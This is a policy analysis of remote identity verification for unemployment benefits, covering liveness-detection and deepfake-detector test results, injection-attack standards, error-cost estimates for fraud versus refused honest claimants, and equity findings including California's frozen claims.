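The Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* gives detailed figures for three systems whose vendors have identified themselves. The threshold for the rate of refusing genuine users was 5%.

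| System | Type | Spoofs accepted | Genuine users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-A 2 (Identy.io) | Active | 0% | 6% |
| PAD-A 5 (Idemia Public Security) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| PAD-P 9 (Paravision) | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| The other four active systems | Active | One met the threshold | One met the threshold |
| The other 11 passive systems | Passive | None met the threshold | Seven met the threshold |

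Most passive systems were good at accepting honest users and poor at stopping spoofs. Eight of the 12 met the threshold for refusals, but only Paravision's met the threshold for accepted spoofs, and only two others came close. Vendors may have set their software to keep refusals low, although the results would look much the same if the software could not tell real users from spoofs.

Paravision's chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, told Biometric Update that the results marked a shift in the market and that passive liveness was no longer the weaker option. Paravision's result supports that claim for its own product. Judging by the results of the other 11 passive systems, an agency that buys passive liveness detection without checking which company makes it will probably get a weak system.

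The best active system accepted no spoofs but would refuse about 60 of every 1,000 honest claimants, compared with fewer than five for Paravision's system. An agency that pays a small benefit to many people might reasonably prefer to accept a few spoofs, while one that can offer refused claimants a quick alternative might prefer the stricter system.

The active and passive results are not fully comparable. The vendor's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), explains that testers gave the passive systems previously collected images, while real users went through the whole capture process with the active ones. An active system's refusals can therefore include people who struggled with the app. The reported times are not directly comparable either. Idemia's active system took an average of 23 seconds for a complete transaction,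 while the 2.3 seconds reported for Paravision's system covers only software processing.

A single rate can also hide a weakness against particular types of attack. The testers divided spoofs into classes A, B and C. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, Aware, which entered both kinds of system, announced that its active one had stopped every attack in classes A and B and its passive one every attack in class C. But the passive system missed the threshold for accepted spoofs, so it must have let through attacks from class A or B, which a buyer who read only the announcement could easily miss.

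Results from an earlier DHS round were more encouraging. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reported that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack, and that the median system accepted only 2% of screen and printout spoofs, although one accepted 88%. In the rally, no passive system stopped every attack. The systems and the spoofs may both have differed between the two rounds, so liveness detection probably did not get worse.

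### Dark rooms and different phones

Claimants at home may have an old phone and poor lighting, and Howard and colleagues measured how much such conditions affect honest users. In September 2024 they paid 634 volunteers to take selfies on the same three phone models as the rally, and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems, each from a different vendor. The vendors had configured their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users.

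The volunteers took their pictures under up to three conditions:

- **Office light.** A staff member guided the volunteer, checked the picture and asked for another if necessary.
- **Low light.** Staff gave the same help, but in near darkness, at 20 lux or less.
- **Automatic capture.** An app guided the volunteer and took the picture without any help from staff. The room was as bright as in the first condition.

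Howard and colleagues then applied a benchmark from DHS's earlier round. A system passed if it refused fewer than 3% of genuine users on each of the three phones. Seven of the nine systems passed in office light, four with automatic capture, and one in low light.

The table gives five of the nine systems, with the refusal rate on whichever phone gave the worst result.

| System | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
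|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |

System C refused nobody in the first two conditions, but in the dark it refused two-thirds of iPhone users and only 4% of people using the Samsung phone. An agency that tested it in its own well-lit offices would not have seen this problem.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the error counts to separate the effects of low light and automatic capture from differences between vendors and phones. Low light roughly quadrupled the odds of refusing a genuine user, and automatic capture doubled them. For a typical system, the model predicts a refusal rate of 1.4% in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The vendor mattered more than either condition, and the phone mattered almost as much as the vendor.

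Automatic capture is the condition closest to a real benefit application, but its light was also warmer and more frontal, so some of the difference may be due to lighting and not to the absence of staff. The low-light condition was harsher than the lighting in most homes in the evening. A real applicant could also switch on a lamp and try again after being refused, whereas the study counted one picture per person on each phone. The percentages are therefore better read as evidence that performance varies a great deal than as forecasts of how many claimants a state would turn away.

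All nine vendors said their systems could detect highly sophisticated attacks, but the study included no spoofs to test this. Howard and colleagues do point out an indirect security risk. Nearly everyone who uses such a system is genuine, so complaints about refusals will far outnumber discovered frauds, and the agency or provider will feel pressure to loosen the threshold. A looser threshold lets in more spoofs in every condition, including good light. The owner of a system that works well in the dark has less reason to loosen the threshold.

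Temoshok and colleagues partly anticipate the problem by requiring providers to test biometric software in conditions substantially similar to those of the real service, including the devices people are likely to use. But NIST sets no limit on these refusals, so a provider could find that its software often refuses people in the dark and still conform.

### Laboratory tests under ISO/IEC 30107-3

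Vendors often cite laboratory tests of their products rather than field tests. The laboratory tests follow ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard that NIST requires for liveness detection. The standard defines the error rates and covers how to plan a test and report the results.

The standard sets no pass mark. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains that laboratories set their own. iBeta, a commercial laboratory accredited through a NIST program, sorts its tests into three levels according to the attacker's resources. The first two limit the tester's time and budget. The third includes custom-made realistic masks and lets the tester adapt the lighting and surroundings to the system under attack, according to *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a post that Biometric Update labels as sponsored. What "iBeta tested" means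 therefore depends on the level.

iBeta, a testing laboratory, passes a system only if it accepts no spoofs, but often allows it to refuse up to 15% of honest users. It publishes the names of vendors that pass but leaves them to disclose their refusal rates, and Paravision says that many do not. A system could pass by being so strict that it turned away 15% of honest claimants. A state that installed it would then probably have to loosen it, and the laboratory result would no longer apply.

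Vendors pay for the test and decide when they are ready. They may retry twice after failing iBeta's readiness review and once after failing the test itself. Retrying is a sensible way to improve a product, but the list of passes doesn't include failed attempts.

Paravision did well in the rally and so has its own reason to prefer it, but its results are still useful because it took both tests. Its system accepted no spoofs and refused no genuine users in iBeta's Level 2 test, but accepted 1.7% of spoofs in the rally. The software versions may have differed, but the gap is consistent with the rally's spoofs being harder or more varied.

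The introduction to the ISO/IEC (2023) standard gives a more basic reason for caution, which is that an error rate for one set of spoofs need not hold for another. A laboratory can test face matching on a representative sample of people and expect similar error rates from a second sample, but it cannot draw a representative sample of spoofs, because an attacker can always use a new material or technique. The result also depends on the tester's skill, and a small change to the hardware or software can make an earlier measurement useless. According to the standard, a second laboratory may not reproduce the first one's figures.

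Average detection rates can also mislead. The standard gives the example of two systems, each facing ten types of spoof. The first stops every spoof of nine types and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second stops 85% of each type. The first has the better average, but once attackers learn about the tenth type they can get in every time. The standard therefore has laboratories rate each type of spoof separately, and a buyer should ask for the worst of those rates.

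A laboratory that reports zero accepted spoofs should also report how many it tried. If it tries 300 spoofs of one type and the system stops them all, the true acceptance rate for that type could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 30 spoofs, it could be almost 10%.

NIST's 7% limit on accepted spoofs is easier to meet than it looks next to the rally's figures, because it applies to the whole system. A spoof counts against the limit only if it passes both the liveness check and the face match, whereas the rally's rate includes every spoof that passes the liveness check. A crude mask that fools the liveness software but looks nothing like the victim would count only in the rally. For a good copy of the victim's face, the two measures should be nearly the same.

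### Attacks that bypass the camera

The most important limit of these tests is that the attacker always presents something to a camera. Testers in the rally and in iBeta's laboratory use physical objects such as masks, prints and screens. The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device.

Tests that use masks and screens do not cover injection attacks, in which an attacker inserts a video into the system instead of showing something to the camera. Many of the signs that liveness software looks for come from the object in front of the lens, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen, and these may be missing from an inserted video. The software may still detect flaws in the video itself, but these tests do not measure how often.

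Playing a deepfake of Baca on a tablet in front of a phone is a presentation attack, which a liveness test can include. If an attacker instead inserts the same video directly into the data that the provider receives, the system's score in that test is little evidence of whether it would detect the video. This applies equally to the system that accepted no spoofs in the rally and to those that accepted many.

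## Fabricated video fed into the check, and attempts to detect it

When Teresa Baca takes a selfie, the provider's software checks a stream of images her phone sends. Those images normally come from the phone's camera, but if an attacker can inject other media in their place, the provider cannot be sure that a camera recorded anything.

An international standard describes nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system, according to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Presentation attacks target the first point, the capture device, while injection attacks target the second, the data traveling from that device to the software that analyzes the face.

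Because the applicant controls the phone, an attacker may have tampered with both the images and the device information the provider receives. The provider has to infer from those data alone whether a camera captured the images.

Kévin Carta, director of the testing company CLR Labs, said the best liveness detection systems easily recognize an attack shown on a screen, which motivates attackers to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. That applies only to the best products, since most passive systems in the DHS rally accepted too many spoofs. But an agency that buys one of the better products should expect some attackers to inject video instead.

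Temoshok and colleagues note that many emerging attacks combine injection with generative AI. The attacker needs a way into the data stream and media that passes as a real person, and generative AI mostly helps with the media. NIST regards every type of remote proofing as vulnerable to these attacks, and considers live document capture and liveness detection "not sufficient to address all possible cases".

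### The controls that NIST requires and recommends

NIST therefore adds several controls for remote sessions, including a requirement that providers use technical means to "increase confidence" that a genuine sensor produced the images. For example, software can check for signs that another program is supplying the pictures or that someone has altered the phone's operating system. Finding such a sign is a good reason to stop the session or ask for another form of proof, although some honest people also modify their phones. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the software detects only the signs it checks for and an attacker may be able to interfere with software running on their own phone.

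Providers must also exchange data only over authenticated protected channels, which are encrypted connections on which the applicant's device has confirmed the provider's identity. These channels stop an outsider from reading Baca's selfie or replacing it in transit. They don't help when the applicant is the attacker, because the attacker feeds in the false video at their own end of the connection, and the encryption protects it like any other video.

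Device attestation offers better evidence about the video's source, but NIST recommends, and does not require, either this or authenticating the camera sensor itself. In a typical design, the phone uses a cryptographic key held in protected hardware to sign a statement about the condition of the device or app, and the provider checks the signature. A more realistic video may well help an attacker get past software that looks for flaws in the images, but it does not help them forge the signature.

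Attestation does not solve the older problem of presentation attacks, because an unaltered phone will film a mask as readily as a face. Some claimants also apply from old phones or library computers that may not support it. NIST does not say why it made attestation optional, but this difficulty is a plausible reason. A state could accept attestation where it is available and ask other claimants for a different proof. Login.gov is moving in this direction. Kimery reports that the General Services Administration is expanding its device-based and cryptographic defenses against deepfakes.

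Providers must also analyze all submitted media for signs of manipulation. This can catch a forgery even if the provider missed how it entered the system. NIST recommends looking for traces of known deepfake tools as well, and using a passive method, which requires no action from the applicant, in every capture. However, looking for forgery won't catch a thief who submits a genuine recording of Baca. To detect a recording, the provider needs to make an unpredictable request, such as an instruction to move, that the recording won't match.

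Finally, NIST recommends that people review the automated results. A reviewer might notice that a dozen applicants are sitting in front of the same curtains, which software that scores one video at a time would miss. Reviewers are less useful for judging whether a single face is real. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), volunteers who watched a mix of real and fake clips identified only 53% of the new AI-generated ones as fake.

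### How detectors perform on unfamiliar fakes

Media analysis has more published test results than the other controls. Researchers usually report the "area under the ROC curve", or AUROC, which is the probability that a deepfake detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video. A perfect detector scores 100%, and one that guesses scores 50%.

The equal error rate is easier to relate to a benefit claim. It is the share of fakes a detector misses when it is adjusted to wrongly flag the same share of real videos.

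DF26 contains 271 real clips of people speaking in public and 2,420 fakes from seven video generators, four commercial and three open-source. Shykula and colleagues ran nine recent detectors on it without retraining them. All nine had been trained on the same collection of manipulated faces, which other researchers published in 2019. For comparison, the table includes results on a 2025 collection of face swaps and talking faces, which resemble the training data more closely.

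| Detector | AUROC, 2025 collection | AUROC, DF26 | Equal error rate, 2025 collection | Equal error rate, DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| PwTF-DVD | 92% | 63% | 16% | 41% |
| GenD-PE | 90% | 70% | 17% | 36% |
| DFD-HR | 82% | 64% | 27% | 41% |
| Effort | 79% | 44% | 30% | 56% |

DFD-FCG had the best score on the 2025 collection but did no better than chance on DF26. Effort scored below 50%, so on average it rated the fakes as slightly more genuine than the real clips. GenD-PE did best on DF26, but a provider could hardly rely on it. If 900 honest claimants and 100 impostors submitted such videos and the provider used the equal-error setting, the detector would flag 64 impostors and 323 honest people. Staff would then have to review 387 sessions, with little chance of telling the fake videos from the real ones themselves.

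The difficulty of the videos doesn't fully explain these results. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one of the open-source generators and then tested it on scenes of a different kind. It scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, although its training data included none of their output. On the fourth it scored 70%, about the same as before. Retraining on a second open-source generator barely changed the average across all generators, and retraining on a third lowered it. Newer training data can help, but a developer may not know in advance which data will work.

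The DF26 clips differ from identity selfies in ways that could affect detection. They are silent, five-second shots of a person addressing an audience or an interviewer, and many depict an invented person generated from a written description, whereas an impostor needs the face of a particular victim. The clips that the open-source models generated from the first frame of a real video are a closer comparison, and these were harder for both detectors and people to identify as fake.

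However, the open-source models took 3 to 33 minutes to produce each clip, so a clip made that way could not respond to an instruction during a live session. Other kinds of deepfake work in real time, and the DF26 results do not show how well a detector would recognize them.

Two of the DF26 researchers, Yermakov and Cech, had developed GenD. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2025) reported that GenD had the best average result across 14 collections dating from 2019 to 2025. GenD's result of 70% a year later is a good reason to distrust a detector's long record of success on older fakes.

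Detectors can work on fakes from generators they were not trained on. *TwinD* (2026) reports that a newer detector averaged an AUROC of 95.6% on 17 sets of such fakes, including those in DF26, and scored no lower than 88.8% on any set. GenD-PE, the best of the older detectors, averaged 20.8 points lower.

TwinD would still make many errors in a benefit system. DFD-FCG had an AUROC of 94% and an equal error rate of 12% on the 2025 collection, so TwinD's equal error rate is probably around one in ten. At that rate, it would flag about 90 impostors and 90 honest people among the same 1,000 claimants. A flag could be useful as one signal among several, but a state could not reasonably deny a claim because of it. The result also comes from TwinD's own developers, and attackers will have access to newer generators.

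### Detection outside the laboratory

Deepfakes that people actually encounter are harder to study because nobody knows which tool produced them. An earlier project, Deepfake-Eval-2024, collected examples that had circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that in that project's tests, open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC, which would bring even an excellent one down to about the level of guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

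NIST's *GenAI* page on a new deepfake benchmark also says that detectors perform 45–50% worse in operational use than in academic tests. This figure is so close to the Deepfake-Eval-2024 result that it probably comes from the same study and isn't a separate measurement. The new benchmark should be more relevant to identity checks than social media clips are. It uses manipulated images of invented people and checks them with face verification software, so that they resemble fakes that could pass a face match.

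One explanation for the gap is that detectors learn shortcuts. If all the fakes in a collection have been compressed in the same way, a detector can score well just by recognizing the compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress to such shortcuts. The review *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) calls performance across different generators the field's central open challenge.

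The same problem affects the miss rates that NIST requires providers to document. A provider that tested its software on old face swaps could truthfully report a 12% miss rate even if the software would miss half of newer fakes. Agencies should also ask which kinds of forgeries the provider used, how old they were, and whether the software was trained on output from the same tools.

The UK Government is testing detection tools on problems that include impersonation and fraud, and plans to use the results to set standards for industry. It has also funded a detection challenge that drew 17 submissions, a few of which went on to benchmark tests and user trials. One lesson was that training data must reflect real use, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new deepfake detection challenge*. A benefit agency would therefore want its provider to train and test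 on selfies from ordinary phones, not only on clips of celebrities and newsreaders.

### What the injection standards test

Until recently, buyers had no common test for injection defenses. Gartner analyst Akif Khan said this had made it hard to compare vendors, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*.

The CEN specification, CEN/TS 18099, fills part of the gap. It distinguishes how an attacker inserts the media from the media itself, and defines a type of attack as a combination of the two. A laboratory can therefore test whether a system detects the insertion, the false media, or both. The laboratory must also test the system with genuine users, because a system could stop every attack by rejecting everyone.

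The specification includes levels of difficulty and a method for rating attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they require, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how easily the attacker can obtain the victim's biometric data. The final decision depends on the weaknesses that testers find and manage to exploit. This makes sense for injection, because an attacker who finds a reliable way in may be able to use it repeatedly.

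Testing under CEN/TS 18099 does not cover presentation attacks, which have their own standard, so a buyer needs both results. The specification also excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store keys. A pass therefore gives little information about how well a provider has implemented attestation that relies on such a chip. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition, has the same exclusions.

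Commercial testing has only just begun. iBeta, a laboratory that also tests liveness detection, introduced injection tests in June 2026 and offers them up to Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Vendors have started to advertise results. NHI Mgmt Group's *CEN/TS 18099 exposes the biometric injection validation gap* relays a claim by the vendor iProov that testers could not establish a working injection method in a 40-day evaluation. If the claim is true, it is good evidence that the product resists injection, but one team's failure does not show how often other attackers would succeed.

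An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft, which ISO plans to publish in 2027. Its scope, published in ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, closely follows the European text. Injection involves both biometrics and cybersecurity, so ISO set up a joint group with experts from both fields, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. The European Association for Biometrics expects the standard to give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block.

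ISO has also approved work on ISO/IEC 26655, a standard for testing how well biometric systems detect deepfakes. ISO's *Biometric deepfake attack detection* lists the standard's aims as making results comparable, repeatable and transparent. Neither document was finished when NIST published its guidelines in July 2025, which may be another reason NIST set a limit for spoofs but none for forged media.

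### The federal rally's 2026 expansion

DHS has recognized the gap in its own tests. In September 2026, it announced that the Remote Identity Validation Rally would explicitly cover deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents, as Kimery reported. According to Newsroom America, which republishes DHS announcements, companies could apply at different times in 2026 for the tracks on document validation, selfie matching and attack detection. DHS also invited applications for a project to share deepfake data, which could ease the shortage of realistic training material.

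The September announcement opened applications and included no results, and the error rates from the 2025 rally do not cover injected or AI-generated media. The new round will be most useful to agencies if DHS reports attacks on the camera separately from attacks on the data stream.

DHS is paying for research on the problem. In late 2024 it asked companies for software to protect live video from injection, and required that it be distinct from existing liveness detection, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks seeks solution to secure live video streams*. It was still looking in 2026, when it gave small businesses until January 20, 2027 to propose ways to distinguish real people from deepfakes online, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Opens 27.1 SBIR Pre-Solicitation With Three New Research Topics* (2026). The first awards, of $175,000 to $265,000, will pay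 for feasibility studies, so any resulting product is unlikely to help a state labor department soon.

### How common the attacks are

The tests show what detectors miss, but not how often anyone sends fabricated video to a benefit agency. Even the 2024 proposal for an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456 Biometric data injection attack detection*, relied on "several examples in the news and in the literature". Examples are enough to justify writing a test, since the attack only has to be possible and harmful, but a state can't use them to estimate its losses.

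Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites a much larger figure, a forecast from a 2026 publication on injection attack detection that attacks will exceed 4 billion by 2028. The forecast includes replayed recordings and other methods that need no generative AI. It also includes attempts that fail, and one criminal with automated software might make thousands of attempts.

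Companies that sell identity checks publish growth rates for deepfakes and injection attacks. These are sales claims unless the company discloses how it counted. A vendor can count only the sessions its software flagged, so its total may rise because it gained customers or improved its detector, and the total leaves out attacks that succeeded. A large percentage increase can also start from a very small number. The figures are reasonable evidence that attackers are trying, but they don't measure what share of unemployment claims involve fabricated media.

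Vendors may also use the same word for different things. A company that counts every altered selfie as a deepfake will report far more deepfakes than one that counts only AI-generated video. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that the vendor Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo have proposed a common vocabulary for selfie fraud.

The audits of pandemic unemployment insurance did not record how impostors passed identity checks, so they do not establish that anyone used synthetic media against a benefit agency. The 2024 warnings from the FBI and the Treasury concerned bank and loan fraud. An agency can reasonably prepare for these attacks, but it should not present the growth rate a vendor reports for them as a measurement of attacks on its own programs.

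Agencies could collect better evidence by asking providers to record suspected injection separately from failed face matches and forged documents, and to report how many flagged applicants later proved genuine. Providers could also run newer detectors on old sessions to find forgeries they missed. That requires keeping the images, which conflicts with claimants' interest in having their biometric data deleted. NIST requires each provider to publish a retention period but leaves its length to the provider and applicable law.

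A state could also invite a random sample of approved claimants to prove their identity again at a job center. Most impostors would presumably stay away, but so would some honest people who had found work or had no transport. Staff would have to follow up on the absences before they could estimate how many impostors had passed.

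## What errors cost: fraud that passes and claimants who are refused

An agency can estimate what its checks would stop and whom they would turn away even if it doesn't know how often it receives forged media. These estimates depend heavily on how many applicants are fraudulent and on whether one forgery can defeat several checks at once.

### One million applications

Suppose a state receives 1,000,000 applications, of which 50,000 are fraudulent, and every fraudster submits a forged license and a false selfie. The provider runs three checks:

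- **Document check.** It accepts 10% of fakes and refuses 10% of genuine documents, the most that NIST allows.
- **Liveness detection.** It accepts 7% of spoofs, about NIST's limit, and refuses 5% of genuine users, the threshold in the DHS rally.
- **Face matching.** It refuses 1% of genuine users, again NIST's limit. It stops no further fraud, because NIST's spoof rate counts only attempts that also pass the match.

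The table follows both groups through the checks, on the assumption that each check makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Stage | Fraudulent applications left | Genuine applications left | Genuine applications refused at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50,000 | 950,000 | |
| After the document check | 5,000 | 855,000 | 95,000 |
| After liveness detection | 350 | 812,250 | 42,750 |
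| After face matching | 350 | About 804,100 | About 8,100 |

The checks stop all but 350 of the frauds, but about 146,000 genuine applicants fail at first. They account for about three in four of the roughly 195,500 applications the provider refuses.

About 25% of the applications refused by the checks are fraudulent, compared with 5% of all applications. A refusal therefore justifies a second look at the applicant, but if the state denied benefits to everyone the checks refused, most of the people it denied would be legitimate claimants.

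The dollar amounts favor having the checks. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser, puts the average benefit at about $330 a week for up to 26 weeks. A fraudulent claim could therefore cost up to $8,580, and stopping 49,650 of them could save up to $426 million. If the 146,000 honest applicants each waited three extra weeks, they would receive about $144 million late. If one in ten gave up instead, they could lose up to $125 million.

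### How much fraud there is to find

The error rates stay the same whatever the share of fraud, but the results do not.

| Share of applications that are fraudulent | Frauds that pass | Genuine applicants refused | Genuine share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 152,000 | 94% |
| 5% | 350 | 146,000 | 75% |
| 15% | 1,050 | 131,000 | 47% |

The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks fraud in California's regular program is probably below 1% of claims. The 15% row is similar to the top of GAO's estimate for the pandemic, although GAO measured the share of money, not of applications. The same checks can therefore be worthwhile in an emergency but not in an ordinary year. But the low ordinary rate partly reflects existing controls, such as asking the former employer, so a state can't expect fraud to stay that low if it removes its checks.

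In 2025, the Social Security Administration began placing a three-day hold on benefit claims made by phone to look for fraud, and the rate it found was at the low end of this scale. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the agency found two probable frauds among more than 110,000 claims, while processing of retirement claims slowed by 25%. It may have missed others, but if it had put the same claimants through the three checks in the example, it would have refused about 17,000 honest people.

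### When one forgery defeats both checks

The figure of 350 holds only if an attacker who gets past the document check is no more likely than any other attacker to get past liveness detection. Temoshok and colleagues advise providers to layer additional checks, and layers work well when they fail for different reasons. But the same guidelines warn that attackers use generative AI against document checks, face matching and human reviewers. The license image and the selfie also come from the same device, so someone who can insert one false file can probably insert another.

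If the errors overlapped completely, so that every spoof that passed liveness detection came with a license that passed the document check, 3,500 frauds would get through instead of 350. Overlap alone could not raise that number further, because liveness detection would still stop 93% of attempts.

Losses would be larger only with forgeries that the tests did not include. If the same set of forged media defeated both checks half the time, 25,000 frauds would pass, about 70 times as many as in the first calculation, and the provider would still refuse the same 146,000 genuine applicants. The 50% rate is an assumption, and nobody has measured such a rate for a complete identity check. It is plausible, though, because several deepfake detectors did little better than chance on output from new generators.

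A state that discovered the problem might add another check. Suppose the new check also analyzes the applicant's images, accepts 10% of frauds in tests and refuses 5% of genuine users.

| How the forgeries behave | Frauds that pass the original checks | Frauds that also pass the added check |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 350 | 35 |
| Errors overlap completely, at the tested rates | 3,500 | 3,500 |
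| New forgeries defeat all the image checks together, half the time | 25,000 | 25,000 |

If honest users fail each check independently, the extra check refuses another 40,000 of them in every row, for a total of about 186,000. Adding checks does little to stop an attack that defeats them all together, but it does refuse more honest users. A check that does not rely on the applicant's pictures, such as a mailed code, would be a better addition.

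Genuine applicants' failures overlap too, because an old phone can blur both the license and the selfie. If the failures overlapped completely, the original checks would refuse only 95,000 genuine applicants, but those would be the people with the worst phones or the most worn cards, and they would fail repeatedly.

If failures were random, a second attempt would cut the number of refused genuine applicants from 146,000 to about 22,000. It would also let in another 350 frauds, or 12,500 if the new forgeries had an even chance of passing each time. But a second attempt does little for someone whose phone or lighting caused the first failure. The study by Howard and colleagues found that nine liveness systems had an average refusal rate of 4% in office light, 8% with automatic capture and 14% in near darkness. If the liveness check refused 14% instead of the example's 5%, the three checks would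 refuse about 222,000 genuine applicants.

### Refusal rates in the federal study

The best evidence on refusals in complete identity checks comes from a GSA study with university researchers. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), 3,991 volunteers used their own phones, at home or elsewhere, to photograph an identity card and take a selfie. Each volunteer tested five commercial products in random order and could be refused at any step, including when taking the pictures.

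The researchers gave the products animal names to hide the vendors' identities. They calculated a margin around each product's average refusal rate and called the product inequitable if the rate for any group by race, sex, age or skin tone fell outside it.

| Product | Genuine users refused | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | None |
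| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | Black users and users with the darkest skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | None reported |

The checks in the worked example refuse 15.4% of genuine applicants, a rate similar to Wombat's or Dingo's. Hedgehog would refuse more than 500,000 of the 950,000 genuine applicants.

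These rates may be too low because Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the study partway and may have been less comfortable with the technology. The rates could also be too high, since volunteers never learned whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again as a real claimant would. The study did not measure how much fraud each product caught, so Marmot's low refusal rate could in principle come from lax checks. Fatima and colleagues argue that even a 10% error rate has to be compared with the alternatives, a trip to an office or a check of personal details that is easier to cheat.

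The study does not report at which step people were refused, so it gives an agency little guidance on what to fix. GSA has said it planned to examine this, and whether owners of newer or more expensive phones fail less often.

Real services rarely report results this clear. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS isn't sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025) reports ID.me's claim that it raised the pass rate at the Internal Revenue Service from 40% under the old system to over 70%. The users who don't pass include impostors and people who quit, so the share of honest taxpayers who fail is unknown. GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025) found that the IRS had set no performance goals of its own for the company. In Biometric Update's *Auditor demands better accounting from IRS for biometric identity proofing*, GAO official McTigue says the IRS needs goals for each of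 its roughly three dozen applications before it can tell whether 70% is good.

Some people fail before they reach the identity checks. According to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov’s persistent technical issues*, the Small Business Administration told GAO that 30% to 40% of its users failed while creating a Login.gov account.

### Who is refused more often

"Equitable" in the GSA study is a weak guarantee. Badger's margin is so wide that it could refuse 22% of one group and 14% of users overall and still count as equitable. NIST's rule that no group may fare more than 25% worse than average would cap that group's refusals at about 18%, but the rule applies only to the biometric software, not to the whole process. The margins are wide because some groups were small, with only 576 volunteers in the group with the darkest skin tones.

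Dingo was the only product whose refusals of that group exceeded the margin, but Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger came close. The same volunteers tested every product, so the four results are not independent. The pattern still deserves a larger study, because a problem shared by most products would leave darker-skinned claimants with few better options.

The Labor Department's inspector general had already raised the issue for unemployment insurance in *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (2023), which reported that 24 of 53 state agencies had hired contractors that used face recognition and warned that the technology might not give claimants equal access to benefits. The warning relied mostly on laboratory research by NIST, which found in 2019 that false non-match rates ranged from below 0.5% to above 10% depending on the software, and were often higher for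 women and younger people.

A later NIST study traced much of that difference to poor photographs, including underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people. An airport can fix this with better cameras and lighting, but claimants at home have to use their own.

NIST also found more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, even in good photographs. The same software may therefore protect people in these groups less well against identity theft.

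The contracts gave claimants little protection either. Eighteen of the 24 didn't specify whether the contractor would compare a selfie with one photo or with many. Searching many photos can wrongly link an honest claimant to someone else's account. At NIST's limit of one wrong result per 1,000 searches, the example's 950,000 genuine applicants would produce up to 950 wrong results. NIST requires a person to review each one before the provider refuses anybody.

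When the inspector general asked, the Labor Department did not know of any specific tests for bias that states had run, though Oregon had paused its automated checks to compare how often different groups completed them. Oregon found gaps between some groups but could not establish the cause, and it ran an outreach campaign in response.

In a report, the Department of Labor's inspector general recommended clear alternatives to face recognition, mandatory testing for bias, and contract terms on storing and destroying data. The department agreed to issue guidance on all three by September 30, 2023. Data on the report list the first recommendation as closed.

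### California's frozen claims

Around the end of 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) suspended payments on about 1.4 million claims, CBS News reported. A consultant had searched nearly 10 million claims for signs of fraud, and EDD stopped the payments before telling the claimants. Starting on January 6, it emailed the claimants in batches with links to ID.me. Claimants told LAist that the process was opaque.

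EDD directed 1.1 million people to verify their identities. As of February 18, about 409,000 had succeeded, 454,000 had never opened the email, and 71,000 had given up or been unable to verify, according to department figures reported in Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*.

The Legislative Analyst's Office reports that 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims proved legitimate. Those workers went several weeks without payments. If each was owed the average benefit, the state was withholding about $200 million a week from them.

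Roughly 190,000 of the 600,000 must have verified after February 18, more than six weeks after the first emails. A state that had treated everyone still unverified on that date as a fraudster would have been wrong about all of them. The 500,000 who never verified were not necessarily impostors either. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that many workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, while others gave up after trying to send documents.

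When California's Employment Development Department estimated $1.3 billion of fraud in the regular state unemployment program, it counted claimants as fraudulent if they did not confirm their identities. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the true figure could be as low as $100 million.

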